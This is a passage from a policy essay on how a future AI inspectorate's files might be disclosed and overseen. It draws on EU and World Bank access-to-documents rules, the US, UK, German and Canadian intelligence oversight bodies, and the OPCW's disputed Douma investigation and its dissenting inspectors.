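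The inspectorates keep information secret by default. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW from releasing information it obtains under the treaty, with three exceptions. Member states can decide to publish general information, a state can agree to the release of information about itself, and the OPCW can release classified information where the treaty's purposes require it. The IAEA has a similar duty of confidentiality under its Statute and its agreements with states.

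Neither inspectorate appears to give the public an enforceable right to documents. Both publish a lot, but they or their member states choose what to publish, and their treaties provide no independent body to hear appeals when a request is refused. A researcher could ask a member government for its copy under a national law, but the third-party rule gives that government a reason to refuse.

In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and three colleagues studied how far the formal rules of 298 bodies in 50 international organisations let outsiders, such as campaign groups and companies, take part in their work from 1950 to 2010. They also tested explanations for the differences. Outsiders' access had grown in every policy area and region. It was greater where an organisation needed their help and where its members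 were more democratic, and smaller where governments were worried about their sovereignty. The researchers also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the influence of a general belief in participation because they had concentrated on unusually open organisations.

The results make the inspectorates' secrecy less surprising, although they concern taking part in meetings rather than getting documents, and a statistical pattern doesn't prove what caused it. Governments worry a great deal about sovereignty when foreigners inspect their nuclear and chemical plants, and inspectors get most of what they need from those governments. An AI inspectorate would cause similar worries, but it might depend more on outside researchers to design its tests. If so, the researchers could ask for better access in return.

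### A legal right in the European Union

Even the World Bank's policy is only a promise, which its executive directors can change. When campaigners urged the Bank in 2009 to recognise access to information as a human right, officials declined. By contrast, EU citizens, residents and businesses have a legal right to documents held by EU institutions, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* explains, and they can go to court if they are refused. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the right covers its files too.

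The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) sets the detailed rules for document requests. An institution has 15 working days to reply, and another 15 if the applicant asks it to reconsider, though it can extend both periods. If only part of a document needs protection, the institution must release the rest.

Every exception in Article 4 of the regulation has a harm test, but a public interest in disclosure can override only some of them. An institution must refuse access, with no override, if release would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or someone's privacy. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, unless there is an overriding public interest. A citizen could therefore argue that the public needs to know about a faulty AI model even if the news would hurt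 its developer, but this argument would fail if the document also showed terrorists how to use the model.

Article 9 adds special rules for *sensitive documents*, meaning those classified "confidential" or higher to protect security, defence or similar interests. Only officials with permission to read such a document may handle a request for it. The institution also needs the consent of whoever produced the document to release it or list it in the public register. If the document is left off the register, citizens may not know it exists, which makes it a deep secret in Pozen's sense.

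EU judges review refusals, but they check some points less closely than others. *Sison v Council* (2007) shows how limited their review is when security is involved. Jose Maria Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in the Netherlands, was on the EU's terrorist list, so banks had to freeze his money. He asked the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, for the documents behind his listing and the names of the states that had supplied them. The Council refused, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal. It ruled that judges should check only whether the Council had followed the procedure, given reasons, got its facts right and avoided an obvious error or a misuse of its powers. Sison's personal need for the documents was irrelevant, because the regulation gives everyone the same right of access. The court also accepted that a state could insist on keeping its identity secret,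 and even the existence of its documents.

Sison had more success challenging the freezing of his funds, which a lower EU court annulled later in 2007, partly because the Council had not told him its reasons. A company suspected by an AI inspectorate might likewise have more success demanding a fair hearing than requesting documents as a member of the public.

However, an institution can't withhold a document simply by citing international relations. In 2009 Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked the Council to release a legal opinion about planned negotiations with the United States on sharing bank-payment data to track terrorists' money. The Council withheld most of it. In *In 't Veld v Council* (2012), the EU's General Court let the Council protect passages about its negotiating aims but annulled other parts of the refusal. The Court of Justice rejected the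 Council's appeal in 2014. Although the Council had wide discretion, it had to explain how release could "specifically and actually" harm the interest at stake, and the risk had to be foreseeable, not hypothetical. Showing that release would reveal a disagreement between EU institutions about the agreement's legal basis was not enough to justify refusal.

Judges can read a disputed document in private, which helps them notice when the reasons for withholding it don't match its contents. But they are unlikely to contradict an expert who says a test result would help someone build a weapon.

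The public cannot obtain documents that officials have not kept. In 2021 it emerged that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the EU was negotiating to buy COVID-19 vaccines. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Access to documents* (2025), a New York Times journalist asked for all their messages from January 2021 to May 2022. The Commission replied that it did not have them. Its internal rules required staff to register only documents with important information that was "not short-lived", according to Access Info (2025), a group that campaigns for open government.

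In May 2025 the General Court annulled the refusal. Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it doesn't hold a document, but the journalist and her newspaper had produced enough evidence to rebut that presumption. The Commission then had to prove its claim and could not. It had relied on assumptions and changing or imprecise information, according to the BBC's *European Commission wrong to deny release of von der Leyen messages*, and had not made clear whether anyone had deleted the messages. The ruling did not itself produce the messages, and no court can order an institution to release messages that no longer exist. If an AI inspectorate's staff discuss a dangerous result with a developer by text message, a right of access will be of little use unless the staff must also save the messages.

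### Asking for an AI inspectorate's file

Suppose that an AI inspectorate has tested a new model and a journalist asks for the whole file. What she gets will depend on whether the inspectorate has copied the World Bank's rules or the EU's:

| Part of the file | World Bank's rules | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing and judging models | Release | Release, except details that would help developers cheat |
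| Budget | Release the annual budget; withhold detailed expenses unless the override applies | Release |
| Staff conflicts of interest | Release the general rules; withhold personal records | Release names and interests if the need for them outweighs privacy |
| Totals, such as how many models failed | Release, unless staff compiled them only for internal decisions | Release |
| Drafts and internal emails | Withhold, often for 20 years, unless the override applies | Withhold if release would seriously harm decision-making, unless the override applies |
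| Documents from the developer | Withhold without the developer's consent | Withhold if release would harm its business, unless the override applies |
| Test questions and dangerous answers | Withhold | Withhold |

These are predictions, because nobody has tested either set of rules on such a file. The prediction about conflicts of interest has some support from a 2015 case. Environmental groups wanted to know which outside expert had made each comment on the EU food safety agency's draft guidance about pesticides. Critics had accused some of the agency's experts of having ties to industry. The Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to reveal the names, because people needed them to check whether the experts were impartial.

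The EU column may be too optimistic about the developer's documents. EU judges have let the Commission presume that almost everything in certain kinds of file, such as those on company mergers, is confidential. The applicant then has to show why a particular document is different. An AI inspectorate would probably ask for the same treatment.

Under the more generous rules, the journalist could learn how the inspectorate chose the model, what the work cost and whether a tester owned shares in the developer. She might also get the overall conclusion, unless officials had classified it. Even then, she could not repeat the test or see the answers that worried the testers.

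Her chances would also depend on how the testers wrote their report. Under the World Bank's rules, one protected paragraph in a 40-page report could keep the whole report closed, because the outside experts can't order the Bank to remove that paragraph and release the rest. The inspectorate could avoid this by putting its test questions and the model's dangerous answers in a separate annex from the start.

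## How well does the oversight of intelligence services work?

No access law would give the journalist the inspectorate's annex of test questions, but someone else could read it on her behalf. Democracies oversee their intelligence services this way, letting a few trusted people see the secrets, question the officials who keep them, and tell everyone else whether something is wrong. The public can't check the evidence, so it has to judge these overseers by their powers, their independence and their record.

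### Who sees the secrets

Until the 1970s, the US Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. That changed after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. In January 1975 the Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church, whose staff of 150 went through more than 100,000 documents, as the Senate history *Church Committee Created* recounts. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed a year later.

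Other overseers include judges who approve surveillance, inspectors general who work inside the agencies, and standing bodies of experts. Their formal powers differ a great deal:

| Overseer | What it may see | What it can compel | What it can publish | Who appoints it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee | Everything significant, though the president may tell only eight congressional leaders about some covert actions | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena | Secrets, if the committee votes for it; the full Senate can decide if the president objects | Party leaders in the Senate |
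| UK Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) | Highly classified material, unless a minister refuses | Information from the agencies, subject to the same refusal | Reports, after the prime minister has removed harmful passages | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government submits, and more if a judge asks | Changes to surveillance plans; companies' cooperation | Opinions, once officials have declassified them | The Chief Justice, from serving federal judges |
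| UK Judicial Commissioners | Warrant applications and the agencies' records | A halt to most surveillance they have not approved | A yearly report, after the prime minister has removed harmful passages | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister |
| Inspector general of the US intelligence community | The agencies' records and staff | Documents from outside government, by subpoena | Reports to the intelligence director and Congress, some of them public | The president, with the Senate's consent |
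| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Any federal security file except cabinet secrets | Documents and explanations, but not changes in policy | A yearly report and unclassified reviews | The cabinet, after the prime minister has consulted party leaders |

The British committee shows how much a minister's veto matters. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to. It had also planned to publish a report on Russian influence in March 2019, but this did not appear until after that December's election. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, suggests that the reason for the delay was the committee's conclusions, not the need to protect secrets.

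The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, controlled the committee's staff and resources even though the committee oversees parts of that department. Its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) called the situation "critical". In April 2026, a minister reported some progress on resources.

Judges can stop an operation before it starts. Under Britain's *double lock*, an officer who wants to read a suspect's messages must first persuade a minister that doing so is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision, and the warrant takes effect only if the judge approves it. In an emergency the officer can begin at once, but the judge must decide within three working days.

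The American surveillance court does something similar when the government wants to wiretap a suspected spy in the United States. Under a law called Section 702, however, its judges don't approve each target, but once a year they approve the rules for collecting foreigners' messages. The court normally hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) says one of them objected that using Section 702 data to vet travellers could expose Americans' identities, and that limits on the practice followed. The court might not otherwise have heard this objection, though the blog considers the limits possibly excessive.

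A judge sees one application at a time, so courts have difficulty noticing when a whole policy is failing. Expert bodies can take a wider view. Before 2019, Canada's main review committee could examine only one intelligence service and had to stop when that service passed a file to the police. Its successor can follow a file from one agency to the next, but it cannot order any agency to change, so it relies on ministers or public pressure.

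### Patrols and alarms

Legislators don't have time to watch every agency. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways legislators can cope. In *police-patrol* oversight, they look for problems by reading reports, holding hearings and inspecting samples of an agency's work. In *fire-alarm* oversight, they wait for outsiders to complain. If a government hospital treats veterans badly, for instance, the patients, their families or a reporter will probably tell Congress.

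McCubbins and Schwartz defended relying on alarms because complaints lead legislators to problems that voters care about, while patrols waste time on agencies that are behaving well. But this works only if people know when an agency has harmed them. Someone whose phone records the government has secretly copied won't know to complain.

Secrecy also blocks most other sources of warning. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called intelligence "a black box" that journalists, interest groups and academics can't watch as they watch the rest of government. Grossman and Simon, who interviewed Graham, conclude in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008) that the committees depend heavily on whistleblowers and leaks. They add that members have little reason to monitor the agencies routinely, because a member who prevents a disaster in a closed hearing can't tell voters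 about it, while one who condemns a failure after newspapers report it gets public credit.

Patrols also require expertise. Zegart found in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that only two of the 535 members of one recent Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Graham told her that learning the basics took about half a member's eight-year term on the committee. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, compared with 104 by the Foreign Affairs Committee. Hearings are a rough measure, as Zegart admits, because staff also ask questions by telephone, and officials may drop a bad plan because they don't want to defend it before the committee.

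Even diligent overseers get most of their information from the agency they oversee. Mary Sturtevant, a Senate committee staffer, made this point in a 1992 article quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013). Mike DeWine, a former senator, told a newspaper that officials answered questions, "but you have to ask the right questions". The overseers of an AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty if they didn't know which tests the inspectors had decided not to run.

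### The telephone records

The bulk collection of Americans' phone records is a good test of oversight because the overseers knew about it for years. President George W. Bush authorised it in October 2001 without a court order, and at first officials told only a few members of Congress. In 2006 the surveillance court approved it under a secret interpretation of "relevant" that later became notorious. The court's order came up for renewal about every ninety days, according to an official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014).

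The court did correct one serious abuse. In January 2009 the government told it that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, although only 1,935 of them met the standard the judges had set. For several months afterwards, the agency needed the court's permission for nearly every search. The judges could restrict the agency once they knew about the problem, but it had lasted almost three years and they learned of it only when the government reported itself. They kept approving the collection of records, and did not publish a full legal explanation until September 2013.

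The intelligence committees knew about the programme too, and most of their members supported it. Before votes to renew the law in 2010 and 2011, the government prepared a classified paper for other legislators, but the House committee did not make the 2011 version available to all representatives. Two senators who opposed the programme, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, could say in public only that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so without revealing the secret.

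Wyden could instead have asked the Senate committee to make the programme public. The resolution that created the committee lets its members vote to publish a secret they think the public should know. If the president objects, the full Senate can approve the disclosure, forbid it or leave the choice to the committee (Anchorage Daily News, 2013). But the committee had never used this power, according to the Star Tribune, and Wyden would probably have lost the vote, because most of his colleagues wanted the programme to continue.

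In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, leaked the court's order to journalists. The programme had lasted more than eleven years without a public debate, but it lost support quickly after the leak. Thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members, for a public report, as Free Government Information recorded. The board had access to the secret evidence, and in January 2014 its members agreed unanimously that the programme had not proved useful in identifying unknown terrorists. A majority also concluded that the law did not permit it, according to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014). The board could only recommend ending the collection, and a year later the government still had not stopped it, as the EFF, a digital-rights group, noted. Congress ended it by law in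 June 2015.

Before 2013, the overseers had the information but the public did not. The committees could reasonably answer that they had judged the programme and approved of it. But voters had no way to discover that they disagreed with their representatives. Once a public debate began, the same evidence that had satisfied the committees did not satisfy an expert board or, eventually, Congress.

### The CIA's prisons and the Senate's computers

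The Senate committee knew less about the CIA's secret prisons. The agency began using harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, in the summer of 2002, and told the committee's leaders about them that September. When Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information, CIA officials did not reply, and noted in internal messages that he would soon leave the committee. The other members heard about the methods on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush told the public about the prisons. By then, according to the committee's later study, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

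The agency's own inspector general, John Helgerson, found out much earlier because he could read its files and interview its staff. In May 2004 he completed a long secret review, in which he reported that some interrogators had gone beyond the methods that government lawyers had approved. He couldn't stop the programme, though. His investigation was good, but it had less effect than it could have because the agency limited who could act on it. Most of the committee's members could not read his review until 2006.

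In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating what the tapes had shown, and in March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry. Its staff eventually received more than six million pages. The CIA insisted that the staff read them in a building it had leased, on computers it had supplied. It had promised that the committee's part of the network would be private. In 2010 the staff noticed that more than 900 documents or pages had disappeared. CIA personnel had removed them without telling the committee.

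The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that agreed with many of their criticisms. In 2013, when the agency officially rejected some of those criticisms, the staff took a printed copy of part of the review back to the Senate. CIA employees then searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had got it. The agency's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. He had himself been a lawyer for the unit that ran the prisons, and the committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times.

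The committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, described the search in a Senate speech in March 2014. The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first denied any hacking, but that July the inspector general confirmed that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files and that the accusation against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. A panel he had appointed later recommended punishing nobody, and the Justice Department charged no one on either side.

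The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument with the administration about what to black out. It concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how brutal the interrogations were and what they had achieved. The agency and most of the committee's Republicans disputed important parts of these findings. The full study, more than 6,700 pages long, is still secret. In 2015 Congress restricted every agency to the interrogation methods in the army's manual.

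The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation is probably the most thorough investigation a legislature has published about a secret service. It came more than a decade after the first interrogations, too late to help the people who had been in the prisons. Overseers with a legal right to see everything can still lose much of that right if the agency chooses where they work, runs their computers and can remove files.

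### Secrets that belong to another country

Intelligence services get much of their information from each other, usually under the third-party rule, which bars the recipient from passing it on without the sender's consent. Governments often treat their own overseers as third parties, so an overseer with the right to see every German secret may still not be allowed to see a file that Germany received from the United States.

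Overseers can be denied information that came from a foreign intelligence service, as Germany's parliament found in 2015. The NSA had given the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, search terms such as phone numbers and email addresses to look for in the communications the BND intercepted. Some of the terms targeted European governments and companies. A parliamentary inquiry asked for the list of terms that the BND had rejected, but the German government refused because the United States had not agreed to its release. The next year the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, ruling that the risk of damaging cooperation with the United States by releasing the list without its consent outweighed the inquiry's need to see the terms.

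As a compromise, the government let a retired federal judge, Kurt Graulich, read the list and report to parliament. He confirmed that the NSA had tried to target European governments. But the government under investigation had chosen him, and the legislators couldn't check whether he had missed anything.

In 2020 the same court took a firmer position. It ruled that the third-party rule must not obstruct the BND's overseers, and that the government should negotiate its agreements with foreign services to ensure this. The ruling treats overseers as part of the state that received the secret. It is the best remedy so far, but a foreign service that dislikes the terms can share less.

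Overseers have also tried to work together. From 2015, review bodies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each examined how their own country's services exchanged data about suspected foreign fighters. They compared methods but could not show each other secret files. Each could check what its own country's services had sent or received, but none could trace a mistake from one country to the next. In Britain, the law still lets a minister withhold a foreign government's information from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee if that government objects and the minister thinks national security requires it.

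### American oversight in 2025 and 2026

The American overseers have recently become much weaker, mainly because the president can dismiss several of them. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government, and that his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work.

President Trump also fired two members of the privacy board without giving a cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). That left the board without the three members it needs to make formal decisions. The two sued, and their lawyer told an appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had changed the board's founding law to make it independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The Supreme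 Court made their case harder in June when it ruled that Congress can't protect the leaders of agencies with significant executive power from dismissal (National Law Review, 2026, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*). The ruling may not apply to a board that only investigates and advises, but its members can't rely on that.

The board's staff have continued to work, and in April 2026 they published a report on Section 702, which The Volokh Conspiracy summarised. FBI searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 per cent complied with the rules. The staff thought recent reforms had discouraged unnecessary searches, though some agents may also have become reluctant to make proper ones. This is some of the better evidence that oversight changes what agencies do, but the reforms came after years of public criticism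 of the FBI.

An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to demand changes to a surveillance law. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026 during a dispute over further reforms, but collection could continue until the surveillance court's yearly approval ran out (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026).

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, showed how slow official channels can be. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The acting inspector general found the first allegation not credible and couldn't assess the second. The employee still had a legal right to take the complaint to the intelligence committees, but first needed instructions from Gabbard's office on how to send it securely.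 The inspector general's office asked for these instructions at least once a month, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026).

Congressional leaders read the complaint in February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it. Gabbard's office blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification, and CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) also mentioned a government shutdown and changes of staff. Gabbard denied wrongdoing, and the new inspector general said he would not have treated the matter as urgent. They may be right about the complaint, but the office it concerned should not have been able to delay it. AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reports that when the employee's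 lawyer offered to brief legislators himself, Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed secrets improperly.

Congress scrutinised the agencies very little in the two years when the president's party controlled both chambers, as Reuters reported in *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, published by The Jerusalem Post. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Jim Himes, who will lead the House Intelligence Committee from January, has promised to investigate whether officials fired analysts for reaching unwelcome conclusions. The committee will have the same legal powers as before, which suggests that oversight depends at least as much on its members' willingness to use those powers as on the powers themselves.

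### What an international AI body would lack

A legislature that creates a national AI inspectorate could fairly easily put it under overseers of this kind by giving a committee or an inspector general access to its files. An international inspectorate is much harder to oversee because it has no single legislature, court or electorate behind it.

The US Congress could end the phone programme by passing a law, and it can cut an agency's budget. An international inspectorate would get its powers from a treaty, which its members could usually change only by agreement. A large member could withhold its contribution, but it might do so to protect itself from inspection. National judges could not provide the missing check, because international organisations normally have immunity in their courts. Voters who thought the overseers were too timid could at most replace their own country's representatives.

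Even choosing the overseers of an international inspectorate would be difficult. The United States trusts its senators with secrets because they are American officials whom it can punish for a leak. China would have no reason to trust them with the layout of its data centres, and the United States would have no more reason to trust Chinese legislators. The third-party rule would also apply to far more of the inspectorate's files than it does to a national service's. A national service produces many of its own secrets and can show them to its overseers, but almost everything the inspectorate knew would come from a state or a company that could object to sharing it.

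## What happens when inspectors disagree or leak?

An inspectorate's staff can read files that its overseers may never see. If the inspectorate makes a serious mistake, or a government misuses it, an employee may be the only person who can warn anyone. To warn the public, she would usually have to break a promise of secrecy. At the OPCW, two inspectors disputed a finding about a chemical attack in Syria, and someone leaked the documents. In Iraq, newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to spy.

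### How the OPCW protects its secrets

The OPCW classifies confidential information, from least to most sensitive, as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), employees sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. Inside the OPCW, they may share confidential information only with colleagues who need it for their work, and they need the Director-General's permission to share it with outsiders.

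The confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's Director-General to investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach of confidentiality, or if a member state alleges one. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. If a state blames the OPCW for a breach, a commission of 20 people, four from each of five regional groups, can consider the dispute, though it has apparently never had to.

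The commission can't help an employee who thinks the OPCW has treated her unfairly. She has to appeal first inside the organisation and then to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose judges hear staff complaints against many international bodies. The tribunal can decide whether her employer followed the rules, but it can't settle a scientific argument.

### The attack at Douma

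On 7 April 2018, while the Syrian army was retaking the town of Douma from rebels, dozens of people died in an apartment building. A gas cylinder lay on its roof, and another on a bed in a building nearby. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels had staged the scene. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syria in response to the deaths, before the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had reached the site.

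The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. On 1 March 2019, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019), it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used one and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It found no nerve agent, and without samples from the bodies it could not link the victims' symptoms to a particular chemical.

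That May a group of academics who doubted the attack published a leaked engineering assessment of the cylinders by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. In October Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft, used the name "Alex" to tell a sympathetic panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated the evidence. WikiLeaks published an internal email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, as Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* recounts.

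The critics could have had a fair complaint about how the OPCW treated them even if the mission was right about the attack.

### Was the finding right?

Henderson thought someone had more likely placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. The mission had consulted three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, and concluded that the cylinders had hit the buildings from above. A second OPCW group, the Investigation and Identification Team, which has the power to name perpetrators, studied the question again in 2021 and 2022 with drop tests and computer models.

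In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, OPCW Director-General Arias (2023) explained why nobody could have thrown the cylinders from a neighbouring roof. The highest neighbouring roof was barely 16 metres above the roofs the cylinders hit. An object dropped from that height lands at about 64 kilometres an hour, which Arias said was too slow to cause the damage. An object dropped from a helicopter several hundred metres up would land several times faster.

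Whelan's objections concerned chemistry and medicine. Chlorine gas reacts with materials such as wood and leaves chlorinated compounds behind. Whelan (2026) complains that the 2019 report did not mention that one group of these compounds was present only at levels expected in nature. The report also omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who, he says, had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths.

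The second team asked laboratories to search their earlier data for particular chemicals and commissioned new analyses. The OPCW (2023) concluded that very high concentrations of chlorine had killed 43 people, whom it could name. Arias explained why so many had died inside the building. Some had sheltered from the bombing in the basement, where chlorine collects because it is heavier than air. Others knew this and climbed towards the upper floors, where the cylinder was releasing the gas.

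The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. It had reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also looked into Syria's and other states' claims of staging and found nothing concrete to support them.

The official finding is therefore probably right, and much better supported than it was in 2019. Neither inspector had seen most of the later evidence. Whelan had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and Arias went beyond it when he told the Security Council that the team's work "proves" the attack could not have been staged. Syria refused to let the team visit the site and later said that an air strike had destroyed the two cylinders, so nobody can examine them again.

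More evidence may appear. Since President Assad fell in December 2024, the new Syrian authorities have given the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). It is not yet clear whether any of them concern Douma.

### Did the OPCW treat the dissenters fairly?

At first Whelan's objections seem to have worked. In June 2018 he protested by email that a shortened version of his draft misrepresented the facts, partly because it said chlorine or a similar chemical had probably come from the cylinders. The interim report the OPCW published two weeks later omitted that statement. According to the OPCW, Whelan confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published version.

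The final report did not mention Henderson's assessment. The OPCW later said it had left the assessment out because the document pointed towards who was to blame, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that it had passed the document to the second team (Al-Bab, 2019). That reason is unconvincing. The mission published its own conclusions about how the cylinders had reached the buildings, so it could have included a paragraph explaining why a colleague disagreed and why it thought he was wrong. Another leaked email appears to show a senior official telling staff to remove the assessment, and all traces of it, from a secure archive.

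The OPCW had a serious complaint against Henderson. Its breach inquiry found that he had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and had asked university professors to study the cylinders, misleading them into thinking the request was official. He gave them a USB drive with Highly Protected files and used his personal Gmail account to exchange drafts. The inquiry also found that Whelan, whom it called Inspector B, had discussed secret information with colleagues who had no need to know it. But it could not show that either man had sent the assessment to the website that published it.

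The inquiry was less independent than it could have been, because the head of the OPCW had chosen a subordinate to investigate people who were accusing the organisation of misconduct. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Odette Melono (2020) told member states that Arias had appointed her, his deputy, to lead the inquiry with the help of two outside investigators. The OPCW's rules allow such an appointment, and neither inspector cooperated with the inquiry.

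The inquiry also did not examine whether the inspectors were right. When Syria asked about this, the OPCW replied that the investigators' task was not to assess the content of the leaked information (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). Yet when Arias presented their report, he told member states that the inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

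Some of Syria's other questions were reasonable, whatever its motives. It asked to see the three engineering experts' reports with the names removed. The OPCW explained why it had been allowed to consult these experts, but did not say whether it would release their reports. Syria also asked about Henderson's claim that only one of the people who drafted the final report, a paramedic, had been to Douma. The OPCW did not address this in its reply.

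Whelan had tried to raise his concerns privately. In March 2019 he wrote to Arias about the missing toxicology, and he later asked for a meeting. In June Arias replied by reminding him of his secrecy agreement. When two former colleagues forwarded another appeal, an official told them that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of this because the OPCW gave the email to the ILO tribunal as evidence. The breach inquiry had also cited his letter to Arias as a sign that he wanted to keep influencing the investigation. An employee who read that would hesitate to write to the head of the organisation, even though an organisation should want a worried expert to do so before he talks to WikiLeaks.

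The tribunal ruled for Whelan in late 2025, nearly six years after the OPCW censured him and barred him from working there again. It set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions because the organisation had not properly told him the charges, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. It awarded him 20,000 euros in damages, though he had asked for 350,000. The tribunal did not rule on what happened at Douma, but his supporters have presented the judgment as proof that he was right about it. ScheerPost (2026), for instance, published the news under a headline about buried evidence.

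### What governments did with the dispute

Governments on both sides had committed themselves to a position before the inspectors found anything. The three that had bombed Syria needed the attack to have been real, and Syria and Russia needed it to have been staged.

In January 2020 Henderson, one of the dissenters, addressed a meeting of Security Council members that Russia had arranged. According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether there had been a chemical attack. He also said that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. Wyn Bowen, a former weapons inspector quoted in the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, saw a concerted Russian effort to undermine the organisation.

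Western governments did not always welcome questions either. In October 2020 Western members of the Security Council voted against letting José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, speak about Douma. The United States had forced him out in 2002, and the ILO tribunal later found his dismissal unlawful. The vote made it easier for Russia to claim that the West had something to hide.

Political statements soon dropped the second team's careful wording. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Result of the OPCW investigation* (2023) announced that the Syrian regime was responsible and left "reasonable grounds" out of its headline. Syria "totally" rejected the report, according to Press TV's *Syria strongly rejects OPCW 'misleading report' on alleged 2018 chemical attack* (2023). If the OPCW had published more of the technical argument in 2019, neither government would probably have changed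 its position, but people without a side to defend would have had more information to judge by.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff and equipment. Iraq lied to it and hid evidence, so from 1996 a team led by Scott Ritter, a former American marine, secretly intercepted Iraqi security forces' radio messages to find out what they were hiding. UNSCOM's leaders approved the interception, which was at least related to the commission's job.

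When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he accused the United States and the Security Council of holding inspectors back. This, rather than spying, was his main complaint. He argued that pretending to control Iraq's weapons was worse than not controlling them. He later complained that American intelligence had taken over the interception work and did not share enough of the results with UNSCOM.

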